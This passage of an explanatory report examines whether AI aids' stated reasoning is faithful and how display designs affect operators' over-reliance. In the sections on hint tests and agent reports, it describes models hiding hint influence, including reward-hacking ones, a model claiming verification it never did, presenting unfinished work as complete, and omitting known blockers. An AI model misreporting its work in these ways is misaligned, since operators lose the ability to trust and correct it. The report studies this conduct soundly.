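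| Dust made a sensor report "clear" with a parcel in front of it | An accurate account of a wrong reading | A camera or a walk along the belt |

In the last case, the text is faithful and the cue summarises it accurately, but the advice is wrong. Accurate reporting lets an operator see what the aid relied on, but it can't correct bad data.

### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

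Nobody can tell from a plausible explanation alone whether it is faithful. Researchers therefore change something in the question and see whether the explanation reflects the change. The most common version uses hints:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as an answer suggested by an expert.
3. They keep only the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
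4. They check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}$$

The answer changed when the hint appeared, so the hint probably influenced it, and reasoning that leaves the hint out is incomplete. This test doesn't require access to the model's internal workings.

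*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study that used six types of hint with exam questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones. This could mislead operators, because people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were more confident in answers with longer explanations.

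The Anthropic researchers also studied models that had learned during training to exploit hints for a higher score. These models used the hints more but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time. Training that rewards only the final answer gives a model no direct incentive to report how it reached that answer.

### Results for newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out their reasoning before answering. They came from nine developers, and several were released in late 2025 or early 2026. The 498 questions covered 57 academic subjects, with an extra set of graduate-level science questions. There were 41,832 runs in total, which matches asking every model each question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint.

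| | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| Best model (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 89.9% |
| Worst model (Seed-1.6-Flash) | 39.7% |
| Hints that suggested an answer, all models | 53.9% |
| Hints that appealed to consistency, all models | 35.5% |

The best model's result shows that low rates are not inevitable. Young found that a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, so an organisation can't assume that a larger model will give more faithful reasons and would have to test the particular model it uses.

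Hints that suggest an answer resemble notes that operators often write. A dispatcher might type "sounds like a panic attack" before asking an aid for its assessment. If the aid agrees because of the note, its answer looks like a second opinion but only repeats the dispatcher's guess. At the rate in the table, the reasoning would show no sign of the note's influence in almost half of the cases where such a note changed the answer.

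These rates depend partly on the method used to decide whether a text "acknowledges" a hint. Young searched for set phrases and then used a panel of three language models. In separate work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three ways of classifying the texts gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For suggested answers, some of the methods agreed only slightly more often than chance (κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A 12.9-point difference is too small to explain the 50-point gap between the best and worst models, but the 53.9% figure for suggested answers is much less reliable.

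A model's reasoning can also disclose some kinds of influence more often than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the argument and so needs discussion, while a helpful one fits. If so, operators will be least likely to read about an influence when it makes the conclusion look better supported.

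OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on models released in July, reports that when a patient had proposed a diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Sol connected that opinion to its conclusion more often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the patient's view but presented its conclusion as if it came from the clinical evidence alone. On moral questions where a user had suggested an answer, however, the newer model was less likely to say that the suggestion had influenced it. A model update can therefore make the reasons an aid gives more faithful for one task and less faithful for another.

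### What the hint test leaves out

The hint test covers only influences that researchers have planted. It can't show whether the rest of an explanation is accurate, and an explanation that mentions an obvious hint may leave out a subtler influence. Young cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that also found frequent unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints. Some changed answers may have nothing to do with the hint, since a model can answer the same question differently on another attempt. Young reduced this risk by setting the models' randomness to zero.

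Another approach alters the reasoning instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also reviews, cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after a serious error is added to its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that part. The answers depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others.

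Reasoning can also come after the decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research that examined models' internal states and found that some settled on an answer early but kept generating reasoning. To a reader, the later steps would look like how the model reached its answer.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Baker and colleagues, in work that Young summarises, argue that reasoning may be informative about a model's behaviour without matching its internal computation exactly. The conveyor supervisor, for example, needs to know about sensor 3 but doesn't need a complete account of how the model reached "safe". Employers could therefore test whether an aid reports the facts that matter in a particular job, rather than whether its reasoning is faithful in general. They could take a few hundred old cases, remove one sensor reading from each, and count how often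 the aid's text mentions the missing reading.

### Reasons that are part of the calculation

Some aids make this kind of check easy because their reasons and their calculation are the same thing. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, give an invented example of a clinic that decides whether patients with chest pain need to see a heart specialist the same day. It uses the score

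$$s = \text{ECG} + \text{troponin} + 0.5 \times \text{age} - \text{other cause}$$

The terms are an abnormal heart tracing, raised troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), an age over 65, and a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Each term is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. Patients who score at least 2 see the specialist.

A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing scores 1.5 while the troponin result is pending. If the result comes back raised, the score becomes 2.5 and the recommendation changes. The nurse can explain the change by pointing to the tracing and the blood test, and anyone can check the explanation by changing a field.

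In the same example, a chat assistant recommends the fast track and gives plausible reasons. A doctor then asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed from raised to normal. The assistant replies that this depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards the fast track. When the real result arrives, the assistant's recommendation and reasons change, but staff cannot check the change against fixed factors.

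Pafla and colleagues don't conclude that simple scores are always better, and their example contains no data on which aid would lead to better decisions. A score ignores anything its designers left out, including details a language model might find in the patient's notes. It also treats a pending test as zero, the same as a normal result, so even this transparent rule can hide a missing measurement unless the display marks the test as pending.

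Young describes a compromise by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into a small program and a computer runs it. The program's steps are guaranteed to be faithful because running them produces the answer. The model could still mistranslate the question, and the method doesn't work for questions that nobody can turn into a program, such as whether a caller sounds frightened.

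### What gets lost between the reasoning and the answer

Even if the full text contains the important fact, the operator may never see it. Reasoning models write a long working text, often called thinking text, before their answer. Young found words related to the hints in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers.

These figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that most of the lost information disappears between the thinking text and the answer, which serves as the summary. Suppose that an answer mentions the hint only if the thinking text does. Out of 100 cases, the thinking text would then omit the hint in about 12. In another 59, the thinking text would include it but the answer would not. Someone who read only the answer would learn of the hint in the remaining 29.

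A word search probably overstates how good the thinking text is, because it can count a passing mention of the hint that doesn't acknowledge its influence. The 87.5% figure is close to the best model's result under the stricter method. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. But answers are also much shorter than thinking texts, so they would leave some things out anyway. The word counts can't show which explanation is right, but the distinction doesn't matter to an operator who sees only the answer.

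Sometimes people ask for summaries that leave out part of the reasoning. For example, the instructions for the brief explanations in Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment ruled out any mention of doubts. A warehouse aid would have to leave out any doubt about sensor 3 to follow the same instructions.

A summary can also go beyond what the work supports. OpenAI recorded one such incident while using GPT-5.6 Sol internally, when the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation but had not done so. After a challenge, the model found that the script simply contained the known result and that the supposed calculation had never produced it. Someone who read only the draft would have had no reason to doubt the claim, although the script held clear evidence of the problem.

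The reasoning and the answer can also contradict each other. In tests where GPT-5.6 Sol's tools had stopped working, its reasoning often noted the failure and sometimes included a plan to be open about it, but the final response could still present unverified work as finished. In a few other cases, the reasoning included a plan not to promise any later work, but the answer promised it anyway. An operator who read only the reasoning in these cases would be reassured, so only someone who compared the two texts would see the mismatch.

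### How often answers hide doubt

To estimate how common such problems would be in ordinary use, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automated judge to label the replies. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies concealed uncertainty about 10% less often than replies GPT-5.5 generated in the same way, and misrepresented completed work about 30% less often.

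This is encouraging, but the estimates are rough. OpenAI used a lenient test of statistical significance and didn't adjust it for the number of comparisons. When it checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5's own conversations, the typical estimate differed from the real rate by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations removes some of that error, but a 10% change is still small compared with it.

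The judge also relied on the model's reasoning to identify these problems. When doubt appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the judge can compare them, but it has much less evidence if the reasoning also omits the doubt. The measurement therefore works best for detecting poor summaries and may miss answers whose reasoning was already incomplete.

### Obstacles missing from agents' reports

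Omissions matter even more when an AI agent has worked alone for an hour and the operator sees only its closing report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) announced two models that performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two of the tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

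*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". "Known" means that the agent had come across the obstacle and left it out of its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", which implies intent. An operator needs to hear about an obstacle, such as a missing file, whether the agent meant to hide it or merely produced a tidy summary.

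Suppose an agent has to check 40 supplier contracts for a certain clause and can't open three of them. If it reports "No problems found in the supplier contracts", the sentence is true of the 37 it read, but the supervisor will probably take it to cover all 40. Nothing in the report gives the supervisor a reason to check the agent's record.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions. That fits the idea that the fault lay mostly in the reporting, because an instruction to report a fact only helps if the agent has that fact. The instructions are part of Codex, so a company that builds its own aid on the same models may not get the same benefit. Fewer omissions could also make the remaining ones harder to catch, because operators who are used to reports that list obstacles may take a report without any as proof that there were none.

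OpenAI also reported mixed results across the two releases. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work less often than its predecessor, while the GPT-6.2 models omitted obstacles more often than theirs. The tests are different, so this isn't evidence of a trend. But an organisation that tested its aid's reports in the summer would have good reason to repeat the test after changing models.

### When opening the detail helps

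Reading the full text exposes an error only if the error leaves a trace there and the operator notices it. The rule for opening the detail used $r$ for the chance that reading exposes an error when the advice is wrong. That chance is a product of two others:

$$r = a \times s$$

Here $a$ is the share of errors that leave a trace in the text, and $s$ is the chance that the operator notices such a trace. In the aquarium task, three of six people noticed the guessed ticket price, which would make $s$ about 0.5.

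The table uses this value and keeps the other figures from the earlier example (10 seconds of reading, 200 seconds for a wrong decision and $f$ = 0.02).

| Errors that leave a trace | r | Opening the text is worthwhile if the chance that the advice is right is |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | Below 87% |
| 40% | 0.2 | Below 68% |
| 10% | 0.05 | Never worthwhile |

Clearer writing and better layout can raise $s$, but they do not affect $a$. An operator who has learned to read an aid's explanations quickly and carefully will still miss a gap that software filled in before the data reached the model. Reading may even do harm in that case, because a text that lists four sensors as clear gives the supervisor another reason to restart the belt.

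A bad summary can also stop the operator from opening a good text. Assume that restarting a blocked belt and refusing to restart a clear one each waste 200 seconds, and that every error leaves a trace. With sensor 3 silent, the advice has a 70% chance of being right, and reading the text would save about 27 seconds on average and take 10. But the cue leaves out the silent sensor and shows 90%. A supervisor who follows the rule would then leave the text closed, because at 90% reading would save only about six seconds.

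The designers of this aid could fix that without a better language model, by using a simple program to count the sensors that are sending a signal and put "3 of 4 sensors" next to the verdict. The count would come straight from the log, so it would be correct even if the model's text or summary left out the gap. It would not help with the dusty sensor, which is still sending a signal.

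## Getting operators to check the advice that matters

A note such as "3 of 4 sensors" helps only if the supervisor reads and understands it before restarting the belt. When designers expect operators to skip that step, they can make it harder to skip. Designs that make people think before they can accept advice are called cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a rule that doctors must first exclude another diagnosis can interrupt a hasty conclusion.

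Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They suspected that people follow or ignore an AI based on a general impression of its competence, and rarely judge each explanation on its merits. If so, interrupting people might change that habit when a better explanation wouldn't.

The researchers had 199 online workers look at photographs of meals and choose which ingredient to replace in order to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Two displays showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Three others used cognitive forcing:

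- One asked for the person's own answer first and then allowed changes.
- One delayed the advice by 30 seconds, with a message that the AI was processing the image.
- One hid the advice until the person pressed a button.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
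| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people follow wrong advice less often, but their overall accuracy barely changed because they also rejected more good suggestions. By a rough calculation from these averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people responded to right and wrong advice as before, overall accuracy would be slightly lower with forcing, at 63% compared with 66% for immediate advice.

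The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. In this experiment, a 30-second wait had no measurable advantage over a button.

### Do people dislike it?

This experiment gives mixed support to cognitive forcing's reputation for annoying users. People rated the forcing displays as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They did not find the task harder, and they were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), a difference that could be due to chance.

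The stronger evidence is that people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this correlation as a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works. But people who noticed the AI's mistakes would naturally like and trust it less, so the causation may partly run in the other direction.

Irritation would probably be worse at work, where an operator may face the same prompt hundreds of times. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort on many kinds of tasks.

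Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of these people's answers that had both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11%. For other people, the share rose from 3% to 6%. The two groups gained about equally on the choice of ingredient alone, so the difference between them is less clear than these figures suggest. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing measures did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in 373 people's judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

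### Asking for a reason

A display could require operators to give a reason before accepting advice, but operators who can see the full reasoning can copy a reason from it. A question about something the reasoning doesn't mention is harder to answer by copying.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such questions with 214 online participants. An AI produced a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. After a first look, one group had to choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed in including it. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only pressed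 "Proceed".

The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental workload. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. In separate interviews, however, 12 participants considered the what-if question more helpful, so choosing between the two based on user preference would have led to the less effective one.

Participants could select an assumption from a list, and the list may have pointed some of them towards the error. The tasks also involved drafts of up to 651 words, in sessions of about an hour. Even a multiple-choice question like this probably takes at least ten seconds, because the operator has to read a step and think about it, so it suits approving an agent's plan better than responding to a collision warning.

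### Six kinds of support compared

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six forms of support with 108 online participants, 18 for each form. Participants chose the better of two meals for a person with type 2 diabetes. They answered 20 questions alone, then with the AI's choice, then with one form of support added. The AI was wrong in 22.5% of cases.

The AI's choice was persuasive even on its own. When it was wrong, people who had been right at first gave up their answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When it was right, people who had been wrong at first switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). People were therefore slightly more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

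| Support added after the AI's choice | Reported effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written explanation | Unclear |
| Labelled pictures of the food | Unclear |
| Confidence figures for the AI and the participant | Improved |
| Participant rates own and AI's confidence | No significant change |
| Three questions from the AI | No significant change |
| Chart of past performance | No significant change |

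The first two effects are unclear because the paper attributes a significant improvement to the pictures in one place and to the written explanation in another. It is also inconsistent about which form of support reduced trust, which is the AI's questions in the text but the performance chart in the results table.

Even the benefit of the confidence figures is doubtful. A language model produced each participant's figure by estimating how likely that person was to choose correctly. The researchers' instructions to the model included the correct answer, so the figure may have given participants a hint that an aid in real use could not provide. Rating confidence and answering questions, the two measures that demanded the most reflection, did not clearly improve accuracy. With only 18 people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

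### Counter-arguments when trust is high

Forcing might do less harm if it were used only when people were likely to misjudge the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used people's trust to choose those moments. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's choice and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was wrong in 29% of cases, or 36% in an overconfident version.

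When doctors and the AI disagreed at first, the doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. In such disagreements, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers addressed this by showing different text when trust was very low or very high. If trust was 4 or lower, the display automatically opened a short explanation supporting the AI's answer, and if it was 9 or 10, the display gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The smartwatch display also opened its detail automatically, but in response to low AI confidence.

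In a final test, 60 laypeople got help from a real language model, and half of them saw this adaptive text. The results again cover only initial disagreements.

| | No adaptive text | Adaptive text |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions at either extreme | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Showing the same text in every case worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations made doctors less accurate, and always showing counter-arguments led to worse results than showing none when people highly trusted the overconfident AI. Choosing when to show the text may therefore matter as much as what it says.

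Some of the benefit could have come from waiting, because people could not submit a final answer until 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared. In a separate experiment, a ten-second pause after the advice, with no added text, reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the advice did not help people with low trust. They had already given their own answer by then, so they had nothing new to consider during the wait.

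Another weakness of the comparison is that the adaptive text could change people's later trust, and so which cases counted as high or low trust. The groups compared in those cases may therefore have differed in more than the text they saw.

Using trust in this way would also be difficult at work. An operator would have to rate the aid after every case, often before knowing whether its advice was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's past interactions instead, but the estimates from their best method had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings. None of the methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

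### Help for people who over-rely

How often a person has followed wrong advice might be a more practical guide than how much they trust the AI. In the alien medicine experiments, over-reliance was a stable habit but hard to predict from personality, so Swaroop and colleagues suggest adjusting the help as people work. Srinivasan and Thomason mention that Swaroop's group has also used probe questions to estimate how likely someone is to over-rely.

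Suppose an employer wants to distinguish operators who follow 70% of wrong advice from those who follow 30%. If it gives everyone five wrong recommendations and flags those who follow at least three, it will sort about 84% of the operators correctly. An aid that errs once in 20 cases would take about 100 cases to produce five errors, and somebody would have to identify them. Planting five errors in a training session would be quicker and safer.

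The aid could then require only the flagged operators to give their own answer before seeing its advice. In the alien task, answering first raised the average time per puzzle from 41 to 55 seconds under the timer, but only from 76 to 79 seconds without it. Personalising the help would spare other operators this delay. However, an operator's tendency to over-rely may change with experience or a new aid, so the employer would need to repeat the probes.

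### Withholding the verdict

An aid can also show evidence without recommending anything, so the operator has no answer to copy. People may then examine the evidence slightly more closely but make worse choices, as the vehicle experiment with and without recommendations showed.

A compromise is to give part of a solution and let the person finish it. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which partial solutions made people rely less on wrong answers than they did with no explanation. Complete solutions reduced this reliance even more, perhaps because they gave people more to check.

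The extra time from withholding a recommendation is the difference between deciding with and without one. In the alien task, people with no AI took longer per puzzle than people who saw the recommendation immediately, by about three seconds with a timer and ten seconds without a timer. They also scored much lower. Withholding the recommendation makes sense mainly when the operator is better than the aid, or in training, where the aim is to maintain the operator's own skill.

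### Explaining the aid's rules beforehand

All of these measures take time during the decision, whereas training can teach operators how an aid works before the task begins. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) studied this kind of training with a simulated ship on course to collide with another.

In their first experiment, 72 psychology students worked through 40 scenarios online. An aid gave its advice 16 seconds into each one, and students then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and enter their choice. They could turn left or right by 15 or 30 degrees, or stay on course. The aid recommended a turn in 32 scenarios and was right in 28 of them (87.5%). In the other eight, it correctly recommended staying on course.

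Before starting, students had learned the rule of the sea that a ship should pass behind the other ship, which usually means turning right. The aid gave equal weight to this rule, the distance between the ships and how far the ship would stray from its course, so it could recommend a left turn if the other two factors outweighed the rule. The instructions covered all three factors but not how the aid combined them.

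Knowing this could stop operators from rejecting good advice. A student who thinks the aid doesn't account for the rule will see its advice to turn left as a mistake, but one who knows it does can infer that another factor mattered more.

| Turn advice | Followed |
|---|---|
| Correct, to the right | 82% |
| Correct, to the left | 61% |
| Correct, either direction | 72% |
| Wrong | 68% |

Pharmer and colleagues compare these results with a 2020 experiment in which the aid did not consider the rule. They report that students in that experiment followed 48% of correct left-turn advice and 85% of wrong advice. On these figures, the newer group was better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, which greater trust alone could not explain.

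But students were not randomly assigned to hear the explanation. The two experiments had different participants, and the aid's calculation had changed along with the instructions. The newer aid penalised left turns, so it may have recommended them only when their advantages were easier to see. Pharmer and colleagues also give two figures for how often the earlier students followed left-turn advice, 48% in one place and 63% in another, without explaining the difference. If 63% is the right comparison, the newer students followed left-turn advice no more often than the earlier ones.

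It is also unclear whether the ships were any safer, because the paper first reports that the distance between them improved on the earlier experiment, then states in its discussion that it did not. In the new experiment, students kept the ships about 61 pixels apart on average when they followed correct turn advice and 32 pixels apart when they rejected it.

The students had plenty of room to improve. They would have turned the right way 87.5% of the time if they had followed every turn recommendation, but at the rates in the table, they did so about 67% of the time. A fairer test would give everyone the same aid and explain its rules to only half.

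### Confidence figures on the same task

The second experiment did compare two groups directly. All 56 students learned which factors the aid considered, and about half also saw a confidence figure with each recommendation. The timing was unchanged, but only 24 of the 32 turn recommendations (75%) were right.

| | Without confidence figures | With confidence figures |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn advice followed | 74.5% | 76.2% |
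| Wrong turn advice followed | 51.3% | 60.6% |
| Trust in the aid (out of 10) | 8.1 | 7.2 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The figures did not help, and the small differences in the first two rows suggest that, if anything, operators were more willing to accept both kinds of advice.

The problem may have been the figures themselves. Pharmer and colleagues tied them to the difficulty of each scenario, but the numbers understated how much the aid's accuracy varied:

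| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Turn advice that was right | Turn advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Low | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |

Students had no way of knowing that advice marked 78% was always right, and they might not have guessed that advice marked 67% was wrong five times in 12. They already followed the aid less on harder scenarios, so they may have gained little from a number that varied by at most 15 points. The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from accurate figures.

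### The case against forcing

The net effect of cognitive forcing depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and operators behave as people did in the meal experiment. Forcing would stop them from following eight wrong recommendations, but it would also make them reject about 48 right ones. A 30-second wait with each recommendation would add up to more than eight hours, or about an hour for every wrong recommendation avoided.

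Forcing can even increase over-reliance, as it did when participants in the student support task had to answer first. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, also mentions research in which cognitive forcing worsened automation bias. It links this to "alert fatigue" among doctors, who may start ignoring interruptions when they get too many.

Making operators wait only in doubtful cases takes less time for each error prevented. Suppose designers can identify 100 cases, out of the 1,000, that together contain half of the errors. A 30-second wait on each of those cases would take 50 minutes in total and prevent operators from accepting four wrong recommendations, or about 12 minutes for each one. Operators would reject only about four additional correct recommendations.

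It is hard to find a good trigger for prompting operators to check the advice. A missing sensor reading is promising because software can detect it without asking the operator. A disagreement between the operator and the aid may also work, but the operator has to answer first. Operators' own sense of difficulty is less reliable, since students who used it to decide when to open the full explanation did not catch more errors.

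### What fits into a few seconds

The times below come from the experiments where possible. Those marked as estimates assume the operator reads a short text and gives a simple response.

| Measure | Extra time per decision | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | 3–14 s | Training, or selected cases with time to spare |
| Delay before the advice | 10–30 s | When the operator has evidence to examine meanwhile |
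| Naming an assumption | 10 s or more (estimate) | Approving plans, or later review |
| Withholding the verdict | 3–10 s | Training |
| Opening the detail automatically | About 15 s | Doubtful cases without an urgent deadline |
| Counter-arguments | 5–15 s (estimate) | Doubtful cases, or later review |
| Teaching the aid's rules | None | Before any task, including urgent ones |

An operator with eight seconds to act can't wait ten seconds or read a paragraph. Teaching operators the aid's rules beforehand is the only measure here that takes none of that time, but the evidence for it is weak. A counter-argument could also fit if designers cut it to a few words, such as "left turn breaks the pass-behind rule", though none of these experiments tested one that short.

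Showing operators the evidence before the advice can give them time to think without delaying the decision. In the ship task, students watched the ships for 16 seconds before the advice appeared, so they could form their own view first. A designer could do the same wherever the evidence reaches the screen before the aid finishes its analysis. Holding back advice that is already available is much harder to justify when operators must act immediately, as with an imminent collision or a cardiac arrest.

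The slower measures can still help operators in urgent jobs when used outside urgent moments. In training, instructors can ask operators for their own answer before showing the AI's, and plant wrong advice to show them which mistakes they tend to accept. After a shift, a supervisor can review a sample of accepted recommendations alongside the counter-arguments. This is too late to change those decisions, but it can show which kinds of wrong advice the whole team keeps accepting.
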